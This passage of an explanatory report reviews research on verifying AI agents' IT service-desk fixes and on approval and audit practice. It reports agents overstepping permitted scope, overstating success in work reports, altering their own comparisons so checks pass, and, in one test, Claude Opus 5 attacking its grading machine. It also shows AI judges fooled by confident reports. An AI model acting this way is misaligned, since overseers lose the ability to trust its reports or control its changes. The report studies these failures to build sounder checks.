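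*Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, so the 95% range for GPT-6 Astra's average runs from 43% to 74%. Three trials per setting are too few to distinguish models with close scores. The researchers planted the faults themselves and chose tasks to probe weaknesses of current models, so the 38% figure doesn't estimate how agents perform on ordinary incidents. None of the tasks has "leave it alone" as the right answer. Fu and colleagues also report no results for human engineers, who might find some of the tasks hard too.

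### Wrong actions and overstepped limits

One benchmark, DBA-Bench, compares automated systems with people at repairing live databases that run PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. This gap is much larger than the *Incident-Arena* scores would suggest, though the tasks and the definitions of a safe repair differ.

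Some fixes fail because the agent takes the wrong action after a correct diagnosis. Fu and colleagues also cite an evaluation called R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. For example, a help-desk agent might correctly work out that an employee's account keeps locking because her old phone is still trying last month's password. If the agent then reset her password, the phone would keep trying the old one, and the account would lock again that afternoon even though her ticket showed an accurate diagnosis and a successful command.

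Agents can also overstep limits on their actions when instructions are unclear. In a study by Ji and colleagues, as Fu and colleagues report it, coding agents did so in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs when the instructions for an operations task left something unspecified. Those instructions were deliberately incomplete, and clearer ones would presumably lower the rate. But employees write most help-desk tickets, and they rarely say what an agent must not touch. For example, an employee might ask an agent to free up space on a shared drive without saying whether it may delete last year's project files.

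In *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues had a detailed record for 439 of the 448 failures that involved an unpermitted change. In 261 of those 439, the agent had altered a different subsystem from the one with the fault, and in 57 it had changed the right setting by too much. When the researchers assigned each failure to a single class, unpermitted changes accounted for 9% of failures for GPT-6 Astra and about 30% for Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and the smaller GPT-5.6 model.

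In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded it by sending it a disguised program, which the machine then ran. Fu and colleagues blame their own setup, which left out the instructions for submitting a repair. The episode is still a reason to make sure that an agent can't interfere with any check on its work.

An agent can also reach the correct final state without following the required procedure. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on an earlier version of the customer-service test, in which 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes had broken a procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check. On a service desk, the right employee might receive the right access without anyone having approved it, and a test that checks only the final records would count that as a success.

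### What an overstated report looks like

The tests above treat an agent's report as either true or false, but real reports usually mix true and false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 reports from logs of real developers working with coding agents. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

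Some of the claims behind the 37% were minor, such as a wrong count of files, and a report can contain one even when the work succeeded, so the figure isn't a rate of failed tasks. To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. The last column of the table below gives invented service-desk equivalents.

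| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 | Example from the study | Service-desk equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the change to the wrong repository | An employee gets access to the test version of payroll, and the ticket says she has payroll access |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from a line that showed only that a check had run | The agent reports no errors after reading the first page of a log |
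| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without ruling out the others | The agent blames the VPN software because the connection returned after a reinstallation |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy on the strength of a result for the old one | The agent cites a successful login from before the change |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one kind. In the examples, the agent had done real work and had real evidence, but it claimed more in its report than the evidence could support. A supervisor who asks only whether the agent did anything, or whether its tests passed, would get a truthful yes in most of these cases.

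Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes. The collection contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it may underrepresent those that are hardest to see, which may include serious ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about a range of failures, including false claims of completion, and the users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. The users were giving opinions about scenarios, and the study did not measure which failures they would actually have caught.

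Yang and colleagues' logs come from developers who chose to record their work on public software projects. IT support staff may use agents differently, and an employee who opens a ticket is much less able than a developer to challenge what the agent reports about the directory.

### AI judges tend to believe a confident report

Advani tested whether a second language model could read the record of each run and tell if the agent had succeeded. The test covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with several versions of the instructions. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.64 on the customer-service runs.

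The judges were responding to the agent's tone. Among failed runs, Advani found that the three judges tested for this rated those with confident closing language about 0.3 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. The judges scored best when they could not see the agent's last message. Telling them exactly what a correct solution required, which even the agent hadn't known, did not raise their score above that. In AppWorld there was no closing message to mislead them, but they seem to have taken a long series of commands as a sign of success, and they scored no better than 0.54.

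Advani got better results with a much simpler tool, a statistical classifier trained on the words in past runs whose true outcome was known. It scored 0.83 on new tasks. When the classifier and the best judge each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's alarms were false. Its score also fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a service desk couldn't expect the same results from a ready-made classifier.

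Advani's judge models are now old, and a more recent result is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the record of the agent's work. When they asked only whether any claims were unfaithful, it found 60% of the unfaithful claims. When they had it check each claim against the record, using the four kinds of error in the table as a guide, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

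These figures don't overturn Advani's, because the two studies measured different things. Advani compared claims with the actual state of the system. Yang and colleagues compared them with human readings of the same records the model saw, so both the people and the model would miss an error that left no trace in those records. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the method, since Advani tried a checklist too and it barely helped the older judges.

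Even recent models differ sharply in what they flag as suspicious. Fu and colleagues used four of them to check the *Incident-Arena* runs for attempts to cheat. Of the same 2,272 runs, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. An organisation that relied on one such judge could report very different levels of misconduct depending on which model it used.

### Tests closer to the help desk

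Two recent tests use tasks that resemble IT service desk work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, including 104 that simulate internal IT support at an online bank and 101 that simulate IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. In one bank scenario, an employee asks for access to an internal application. The agent has to check her role, existing access and required approvals, and a program then inspects the records for the right change and for any unauthorised ones. In one consulting scenario, which tests ticket closure, the agent enrols a new employee in her remaining courses and must leave the ticket open until she completes them.

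Each of 14 models tried every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best on both sets, with 71% of its attempts correct at the bank and 66% at the consulting firm. The models averaged 37% and 36%. Their average in the retail part of the same test was 59%, so good results in retail customer service probably overstate how well an agent would do on a help desk.

The models were also inconsistent. Over all 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5 got 66.5% of its attempts right, but it solved only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. An agent that handles a ticket correctly once may therefore get an identical one wrong later.

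On average, about 80% of the failures occurred mainly because the agent didn't recover from an error, such as a failed lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, a command ran successfully but made the wrong change, and in some cases the agent then reported success. Li and colleagues don't count how many failures ended with such a report, so their study doesn't show how often agents in IT support falsely report success.

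*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) reports tests that ServiceNow staff ran on the company's own ITSM platform. The 330 tasks involved finding, creating and changing records, or ordering equipment, and a program checked the resulting state. Agents that wrote their own commands completed 74% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model, and agents that worked through a web browser completed 62% to 78%. Agents with a fixed set of tools completed only 12% to 19%. Their tools came from an open-source set that lacked commands for many of the tasks, so this result doesn't measure ServiceNow's product. One of these agents, asked to order an iPad, found no tool for placing orders and created a support ticket instead. The tests can't confirm or refute the company's claim that its agents handle over 90% of its employees' requests, because many live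 requests are simpler than the test tasks.

Telephone banking is further from IT support, but it raises the same problem of verifying identity. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on 3,300 simulated calls about payment cards, and the agents completed 63% of them correctly. The researchers' company, Veris AI, runs the simulation platform they used. Their grading compares what the agent told the caller with what its tools did, so an agent that said it had frozen a card without doing so would fail. They also report that agents that rightly refused to act for an unverified caller would still reveal which detail was wrong. On a help desk, someone trying to take over an employee's account would then know what to correct before calling again.

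Help-desk agents should also report false successes like those found in customer service, because the work has the same form. A person asks for something, a policy restricts what the agent may do, and the agent changes records that the person can't see. The rates may differ, though. On the bank's IT tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed 29% of its attempts. If false successes made up between 3% and 47% of those failures, as in Advani's three customer-service domains, then between 1% and 14% of all attempts would end in a false claim. That range is too wide to plan with, and it combines results from different models and tasks. For routine password resets, the rate might be below 1%.

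Which domain fits best may depend on the ticket. False claims about a VPN connection may be fairly rare, since the employee can test it herself, much as the simulated telecom customers could. The airline and retail results are a more cautious guide for changes to her permissions.

Server repair differs from help desk work, where most first-line fixes affect one person and an account reset doesn't have to survive heavy traffic. But help desk fixes can also fail to last. If an agent puts an employee back in the VPN group but the personnel system still lists her under a department without remote access, the next overnight update may remove her again. A test connection that afternoon would still succeed, much like the database writes that went through just before the fault came back.

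## How can an automated resolution be verified?

An agent has resolved a ticket correctly if five conditions hold: the requester was entitled to what the agent did, the systems reached the intended state, the service works for the user, the fix lasts, and nothing changed outside the permitted scope. Each can fail while the other four hold, so a harmful repair can pass a test that covers only some of them.

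| Condition | A repair that fails only this condition |
|---|---|
| Entitlement | A thief with an employee's stolen chat session asks for a password reset. The new password works and the agent changes nothing else |
| Intended state | A ticket asks for version 5.2 of a program, which closes a security hole. The agent installs 5.1, and the employee notices no difference |
| Working service | The agent puts an employee in the right VPN group, but her VPN software is too old to connect |
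| Lasting result | The agent raises the memory limit of a running server, and the old limit comes back at the next restart |
| Permitted scope | To let one employee use a printer, the agent opens it to the whole company |

Entitlement is easy to leave out because it concerns the request and not the repair. Checking it means confirming that the requester is who she claims to be and that she may have what she asked for. When an automatic alert starts a server repair, nobody has made a request, so the check is whether the service's owner has authorised the agent to take this action on this service.

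When the correct response is to refuse, the test is that nothing changed. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate older desktop programs such as dental-office software, typically counts a failed run as clean only if the files and database records it monitors are unchanged. A service desk can apply the same test to a refused access request.

### What a successful response proves

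As in the VPN example, a success message shows only that a program accepted the command and perhaps that one record changed. Other software may then react to that change, and the agent gets no message when it does.

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *World of Workflows*, using a ServiceNow test system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are automatic procedures that respond to changes in records. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. A workflow lowers her security clearance because she now holds more than three items, and another workflow then takes away any item that requires a higher clearance than she now has, but the agent has received only success messages.

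In one study, four models each did 50 tasks of about 13 steps, once with only the tools' responses and once with a log of every resulting database change as well.

| Model | Reached the goal, responses only | Also broke no rule | Reached the goal, with change log | Also broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
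| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

These models are about a year old, and a score of 2% on 50 tasks is a single success. The benchmark is also designed around hidden effects, so its rates are weak evidence about ordinary tickets. The gap between reaching the goal and reaching it without breaking a rule is the relevant result here. A checker that looked only at the goal would have passed most of the runs that broke a rule. The log helped every model, but even with it, about half or more of the runs that reached the goal broke a rule.

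Gupta and colleagues note that such logs are expensive and slow, and often require extra access rights. That is a reason to give the log to a separate checker, which needs broad read access but no write access.

### Why the checker needs its own evidence

An agent asked to verify its own work will usually report that it has. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs on difficult computer tasks. In 35 of them, the agent finished with a report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something outside its own work.

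These agents did not know the acceptance test, so they had to invent their own. On a task where the output had to match a reference image, two set-ups both reached a comparison with no differences, one by repairing the output and the other by changing what it compared. A help-desk agent could do something similar without any intent to deceive, for example by testing access to a shared folder with its own account, which can open everything.

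An agent sometimes already has evidence that it has failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A fresh AI judge, shown only the final camera images that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. A second check is therefore useful even without new evidence, although this one missed between 19% and 30% of the false claims. In IT service management, an error such as a wrong directory permission may also be harder to spot than a dropped object.

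*RUIBench* also tested telling agents which of their actions had failed. With this feedback, the share of failed attempts that agents claimed to have completed fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but did not increase the number of tasks that succeeded. Confirming that each command worked is a poor substitute for checking the whole task, because an agent can successfully carry out every step of the wrong plan.

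The checker should use its own read-only account and read data directly from the system that holds it, not through the tool that made the change. Somebody other than the agent should write the postconditions before the agent starts work. The checker can use the agent's report to decide where to look, but shouldn't count it as evidence that a postcondition holds.

### The checks, in order

Verification starts with a precondition query, run before the agent changes anything. The query establishes who is making the request, whether they are entitled to the result, and what state the system is in. Bechard and colleagues queried ServiceNow both before and after each test run, so that a task could not pass if the agent had done nothing. The same applies to live tickets. If an account was never locked, "unlocking" it repairs nothing and the real fault remains.

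Code can make part of this decision. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, turned written policies into a program that checks every action an agent proposes. A separate component gathers facts, such as how many open incidents an employee has or what an asset costs. The program then allows the action, requests more evidence or blocks it, and the agent cannot bypass the decision. With an added method for discovering hidden rules, the system safely completed 5 to 15 percentage points more of the *World of Workflows* tasks than the best competing method. But a language model still gathers the facts, and Gao and colleagues warn that the program can approve an unsafe action if it applies a correct rule to outdated facts.

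The next step is a dry run, if the system offers one. The system processes the command and returns the expected result without saving it. This catches misspelt names and missing permissions, and may also reveal that a command meant for one account would alter forty. A dry run generally can't predict how other workflows will respond or how a service will perform afterwards.

After the change, the checker reads the new state through a separate channel. For example, if the agent used an account-management tool, the checker queries the directory directly. It may have to wait, because large directories run on several servers that take time to copy changes to each other.

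Checking a single measurement can be too narrow a test of whether a fix worked. *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that plants faults in small test services and checks only the measurement tied to each fault. If the fault overloads a service's processor, the benchmark checks only that service's processor use. The paper describes this verification as 100% accurate, which may be true of whether the measurement has recovered. But an agent could also lower processor use by cutting the service off from its users, and the check would still pass.

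A functional test therefore has to do what the user does. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. A single search on the page would have exposed the failure, which reading back the setting would have missed. In another case, an agent had to give old and new database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Its two tests passed and it announced that all tasks were complete, but the tests had not covered some tables whose keys combined several columns, and its code had skipped the indexes for those tables.

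Services with many users also need a period of observation under normal load. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a new release of a payment service never clears its temporary data. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and the checkout system retries them, which adds more traffic. Restarting part of the service may speed it up for a while, but the fault remains. Returning to the earlier release removes the cause. Even then, Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when it meets its performance targets and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable level.

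The recheck after a restart or delay tests whether the repair lasts. Fu and colleagues do this in their tests by restarting the service or triggering the fault again. On a live system, it is often better to wait for the event most likely to undo the repair, such as the nightly update from the personnel system or Monday's surge in logins, because a fixed delay of an hour would miss both.

The checker then compares everything that changed with what the agent was allowed to change. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, does this by comparing the database before and after a run. Each task lists which records the agent should add, delete or update, and how many. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero. Li and colleagues' comparison also catches duplicate records.

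The comparison is harder on a live system because colleagues and the system itself are also changing records at the same time. One command in the *World of Workflows* paper produced 88 logged changes in four tables, including tables that track service-level targets. A checker that treated all of them as errors would raise too many false alarms to be useful. A practical checker would list the automatic changes that normally follow each type of action and flag only the rest.

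These checkers also need testing. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a method for finding unwanted changes that a benchmark's rules would let through, and applies it to 48 tasks in simulated everyday apps and 39 on ServiceNow. Testers must be able to restore the starting state, so an organisation would have to use the method on a test copy of its service desk rather than the live one.

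The last check is to ask the user to confirm the fix. A specific question such as "Can you open the March payroll report?" is more useful than "Is your issue resolved?", which users may answer yes to out of politeness. If the user doesn't reply, the fix remains unconfirmed, even if the ticket is closed.

### A locked account

Suppose an employee writes in the company chat that her account is locked, and the service desk lets its agent unlock ordinary staff accounts without approval. The thresholds below are invented, but a program can check whether each postcondition is true.

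| Condition | Postcondition |
|---|---|
| Entitlement | The requester approved a prompt on a phone that she registered at least 30 days ago. She is a current employee, and her account has no administrator rights and no security hold |
| Intended state | Within 15 minutes of the command, every directory server shows the account as unlocked |
| Working service | The sign-in log shows a successful sign-in from her usual laptop after the unlock |
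| Lasting result | The account does not lock again within 24 hours |
| Permitted scope | The agent altered nothing except the lock on this account |

The 30-day rule exists because a thief who had taken over the chat account might also have registered a new phone. The precondition query should also establish why the account locked. Twelve failed attempts from the employee's own phone suggest an old saved password. If there were three hundred attempts from a country she has never visited, somebody is probably guessing her password, so the agent should leave the account locked and pass the ticket to the security team.

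If the cause is harmless, the agent sends the unlock command and gets a success message. The checker then reads the lock status from each directory server, using its own account. If three of the four servers show the account as unlocked but the last one is a few minutes behind, the checker waits and reads the status again.

The employee has to do the functional test herself, because the agent would need her password to sign in as her. If she doesn't sign in until the next morning, the ticket should stay unconfirmed overnight. The following day's recheck matters because her phone could lock the account again, so the closing question should be whether email works on both her laptop and her phone.

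Two of the checks add little when the agent is unlocking a single account. A dry run shows almost nothing that the precondition query hasn't already established, and one person's account has no load to observe.

### An exhausted connection pool

The second ticket starts with an alert that the company's expenses service has become slow. The service runs as four identical copies, and each keeps a pool of 20 open connections to a database. A request borrows a connection and returns it when finished. When all 20 are in use, new requests wait.

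Last night's release contains a bug, and each copy of the service now fails to return one connection to its pool every ten minutes, so a pool of 20 is empty after three hours and twenty minutes. If the agent restarts the service, the pools refill and the service immediately speeds up. This repair would pass a five-minute test, but the service would be slow again by early afternoon.

The agent might instead raise each pool to 40 connections. The four copies of the expenses service could then take up to 160, but the database accepts only 100, which other applications share. Those applications could start to fail while the expenses service looked healthy, and the larger pools would still run out eventually. The right repair is to return the service to its previous release.

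| Condition | Postcondition |
|---|---|
| Entitlement | The owner has authorised the agent to return this service to its previous release, and nobody else is changing the service |
| Intended state | All four copies run the previous release, each with a pool of 20 |
| Working service | For 30 minutes, with at least 200 requests a minute, 95% finish within half a second and fewer than 0.5% fail. The queue of unprocessed claims is below 50 |
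| Lasting result | No copy has more than 15 connections in use at any time in the next 24 hours. A copy that restarts comes back with the previous release |
| Permitted scope | The database limit is still 100, other applications have normal error rates, and every claim submitted before the repair is still there |

The minimum of 200 requests a minute is needed because an idle service will easily meet a speed target. The limit of 15 connections gives early warning because, if the leak were still there, a copy of the service would exceed the limit in under three hours, before users noticed any delay.

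Before rolling back last night's release, the agent should check whether that release changed the database structure. If it did, the old software may be unable to read claims that employees submitted this morning. A dry run of the rollback command would probably not detect this. After the rollback, the checker submits a test claim, reads it back and deletes it. This test is needed because a fast error page would also meet the speed target if the service wrongly labelled it a success. The checker also confirms that the deployment settings specify the previous release. If they don't, the next scheduled deployment will bring the leak back.

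### Undoing a repair that fails

A rollback repaired the expenses service. Rollback can also protect a system from an agent's mistakes, and *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version of this idea. STRATUS is a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services without human approval. Its central rule is that a repair attempt must not leave the system worse than before.

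To apply the rule, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. It uses a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × breached service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If severity has risen, a separate agent undoes the changes; otherwise, they stay. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so the repair stays. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

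Between repair attempts, severity can never be above its level when the incident began, because no step leaves it higher than before. Steps that only read data do not change severity. A repair is kept only if it has not raised severity, and undoing a repair returns severity to its earlier value.

This argument depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, the undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each attempt has a limited number of commands. STRATUS enforces the first by locking out its other agents, but a human engineer working on the same outage may not respect that lock. The proof also treats the system as unchanging while the agents only read from it, although a real outage can get worse on its own.

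The guarantee also doesn't rule out all harm. Users feel the rise in severity from 15 to 30 before the undo takes effect. Because severity is a sum, a repair that clears three alerts for one group of customers but sets off two equally weighted alerts for another lowers the total and stays in place. Damage that sets off no alert, such as an overly broad permission, isn't counted.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two benchmarks. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems, against 6 for the best competing agent, but took more than three times as long. On ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 (50%), while the competing agent's success rate was 9.2%.

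| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retries without undoing the failed attempt | 23.1% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The AIOpsLab column is good evidence for the undo, though it covers only 13 problems. Only two of the first attempts worked, and retrying without undoing the damage from a failed attempt added just one more success. On ITBench the undo made no difference to the success rate. Chen and colleagues explain that in eight of the ITBench problems, restarting the affected part of the application was enough to clear the planted fault. They acknowledge that this might not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. Success on ITBench is also measured mainly by whether alerts have stopped, and a restart can stop alerts without repairing anything.

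STRATUS itself uses stronger evidence. Before stopping, it checks whether the alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and all components are running. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was using the wrong program file. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept working. After it corrected the file, none of 120 requests failed. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the no-worsening guarantee is conditional and that nobody has measured it in production.

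Some actions can't be undone, so STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones that it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo is not yet possible for some changes inside applications and for effects outside the system.

Some service desk actions can't be fully undone, and disclosing a password is the clearest case. Suppose an agent sends a temporary password to someone impersonating an employee. The agent can stop further access by changing the password again and ending every open session, but it can't take back the emails that the impostor has already read. Restoring the directory to its earlier state wouldn't help, and a full restore could make the old password valid again. An agent also can't recall a message sent to a customer, or recover files from a wiped laptop that had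 no backup. Later checks can only limit the damage from such actions, so the entitlement check has to be right the first time.

### When a command times out

A command that gets no reply may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the reply was lost, as with the hospital's duplicate order. An agent that treats a missing reply as failure will send the command again.

Whether repeating a command does harm depends on the command. Unlocking an account twice has the same effect as unlocking it once, a property that engineers call idempotence. But a repeated laptop order produces a second laptop, and a second password reset makes the first temporary password useless, perhaps before the employee has used it. The agent's wording can also matter. "Set the pool to 30 connections" is safe to repeat, but "add 10 connections" isn't.

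A common safeguard against duplicate actions is to attach a unique identifier to each request. If the receiving system gets the same identifier again, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action. The agent must reuse the identifier when it retries, because the system would treat a retry with a new one as a separate request.

If a system doesn't support this, the agent should read the current state before trying again, for instance by searching for an order that carries the ticket number. This check can also fail, because a slow system may still be processing the first order and not show it yet. For expensive or irreversible actions, it is safer to mark the result as unknown, wait longer than the longest time the system normally takes, and pass the ticket to a person if the result is still unclear.

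### Rule-based checkers and AI judges

Most of the postconditions above suit a rule-based checker, a program that compares recorded facts with fixed criteria. It gives the same answer each time, which an AI judge may not, and an auditor can see which rule failed. The AI judges that Advani tested also tended to mistake a confident report for evidence of success.

Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, considered three ways to apply policy to plans that language models drafted for 200 real security incidents at a financial institution: putting the policy in the model's instructions, using an AI judge, or writing a rule-based checker. They rejected the judge because it would add a second unpredictable decision that somebody would have to audit. Putting the same policy text in the instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans break the rules much more often and barely changed GPT-5.2's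 plans.

Their checker can add a required step, insert a step that must come first, or remove an action that lacks approval. If a plan consists only of restoring an infected computer, for example, the checker first adds a step to collect evidence, which restoration could destroy. It then removes the restoration if nobody has approved it. Across the incidents, it removed 466 unapproved actions, and the plans still covered as many of the human analysts' steps as before. However, the test was narrow because the plans could contain only five kinds of action and only two rules, both about approval, were triggered. The checker also examined only the plans, not their results, so it could not show whether an approved action would have worked.

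A rule-based checker catches only the mistakes that its rules cover. If the only rule is that the employee can print, the checker will pass a fix that opened the printer to the whole company. Some requirements are also hard to state as rules. For 30 of their 507 tasks, Li and colleagues added a yes-or-no question in plain language about the agent's final reply, because the database could not show whether the reply met the requirement. A service desk has the same difficulty checking an agent's explanation of why an employee can't have access.

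A reasonable approach is to use rules to decide anything that a system can look up, and AI judges to assess wording and spot oddities that no rule covers. A ticket can go to a person if a judge flags it, but a judge's approval shouldn't override a failed rule check. An organisation also needs to test the judge on tickets with known outcomes, including some failed resolutions that look successful.

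### How many tickets to audit

Programs can quickly run lookups and comparisons on every ticket. For a full audit, a person may need ten minutes or more to determine why an employee received access and whether she should have. A service desk that doesn't have time to audit every ticket can audit a random sample and estimate the error rate.

If auditors examine 200 randomly chosen tickets and find six errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, but a different 200 tickets might have contained three errors or ten. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is about 1.4% to 6.4%. At 10,000 tickets a month, that is about 140 to 640 wrong resolutions.

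Finding no errors in a sample of tickets doesn't show that the rest have none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 tickets would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a clean audit of that size is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean tickets gives this approximate upper limit for other sample sizes. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean tickets.

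A simple random sample also wastes effort on the most common tickets. If a service desk's agent closed 9,000 password and unlock tickets, 900 software installations and 100 permission changes in a month, a random sample of 300 would include about three permission changes. If a tenth of permission changes were wrong, those three would have a 73% chance of containing no error.

Stratified sampling divides the tickets into groups by kind and samples each group separately. The desk could audit 100 tickets of each kind, which would cover every permission change for the same total effort.

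| Type of ticket | Tickets | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and unlocks | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| Software installations | 900 | 100 | 3 | 27 |
| Permission changes | 100 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 12 | 125 |

The auditors found 12 errors in 300 tickets, or 4%, which overstates the desk's error rate because they deliberately examined a large share of the riskiest tickets. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 125 errors in 10,000 tickets, or 1.25%. Most of those estimated errors are extrapolated from one wrong password ticket. The 95% range for the error rate on password tickets is about 0.2% to 5.4%, so a manager who needs a more precise overall figure should audit more of them. The eight wrong permission changes are an exact count, assuming the auditors made no mistakes, and staff can correct all of them.

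The calculations assume that errors are independent, which fits a team of technicians better than an agent. If the agent misreads one group name, it may make the same mistake on every ticket that mentions that group. Auditors who find an error should therefore search all the month's tickets for the same pattern. They should exclude the tickets they find in that search from the estimated error rate, along with any they examined because of a complaint, since neither set is a random sample.

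Auditors should also choose the sample after the tickets have closed, so that neither the agent nor its vendor can treat those tickets differently. They need records from before and after each change, because a directory examined three weeks later may reflect changes made by someone else. It helps to judge the evidence before reading the agent's account of what it did.

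## How do people supervise the agents, and which actions need approval?

An audit of closed tickets may find an agent's mistake days or weeks after the agent made it. That is soon enough for an outdated program on one laptop, but not for a deleted customer database. An organisation therefore has to decide which actions a person should approve beforehand, which somebody should watch as they happen, and which can be reviewed afterwards in the audit.

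### Approval, live monitoring and later review

*Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide from Atlassian, which makes the Jira ticketing system, uses the usual industry names for these arrangements. A person is "in the loop" if the agent waits for her approval, "on the loop" if she watches it work and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if she only reviews its work later.

| Arrangement | Who does it | What they see | When they can intervene |
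|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The employee's manager, the system's owner or the engineer on duty | The proposed action and the agent's reasons for it | Before anything changes |
| Live monitoring | A service-desk manager or shift supervisor | Actions in progress, and alerts about unusual ones | Seconds or minutes after the action starts |
| Later review | An auditor or a senior technician | Tickets, logs and the resulting state of the systems | Hours or weeks afterwards |

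Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs services in Microsoft's cloud, has an approval step called Review mode. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use. It proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve, so the application stays slow until one of them responds.

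An approver would need more information than this prompt contains, such as whether a restart will lose anyone's unsaved work and whether the application also restarted yesterday, which would suggest a fault that restarting doesn't fix. She also has to know the subject. An employee's manager can say whether the employee needs the payroll folder, but probably can't judge a firewall rule. Even a qualified approver may miss a bad proposal.

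Live monitoring works only if the supervisor can step in before most of the harm is done. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and starts removing employees from the VPN group, one every two seconds. If the supervisor takes three minutes to notice and stop it, 90 people lose access. She can restore their access, and no one else is affected. But if the agent sends one command that deletes a database, the deletion may finish before she has read the command. A supervisor watching forty agents can't follow each action, so she depends on alerts set up in advance.

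Reviewing an agent's work after it acts can prevent only later mistakes, so it matters how soon the review happens. If an agent handles 500 requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it will make 70 mistakes between weekly reviews. Reviewers can work from a sample. Atlassian says an automatic rule in Jira can flag a set percentage of the agent's finished items for a person to audit.

### When a fix is also a change

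IT departments already had rules for deciding who approves a change, long before they had agents. ITIL distinguishes three kinds of change:

- A standard change is low-risk and familiar, and follows a documented procedure that the organisation has approved in advance. Installing a listed program on a laptop is a typical case.
- A normal change needs somebody to assess its risks and somebody with the right authority to approve it. For a large change, that may mean a committee and a date two weeks away.
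- An emergency change can't wait for this process, usually because a serious outage is under way. Fewer people assess it, and they may complete the records afterwards.

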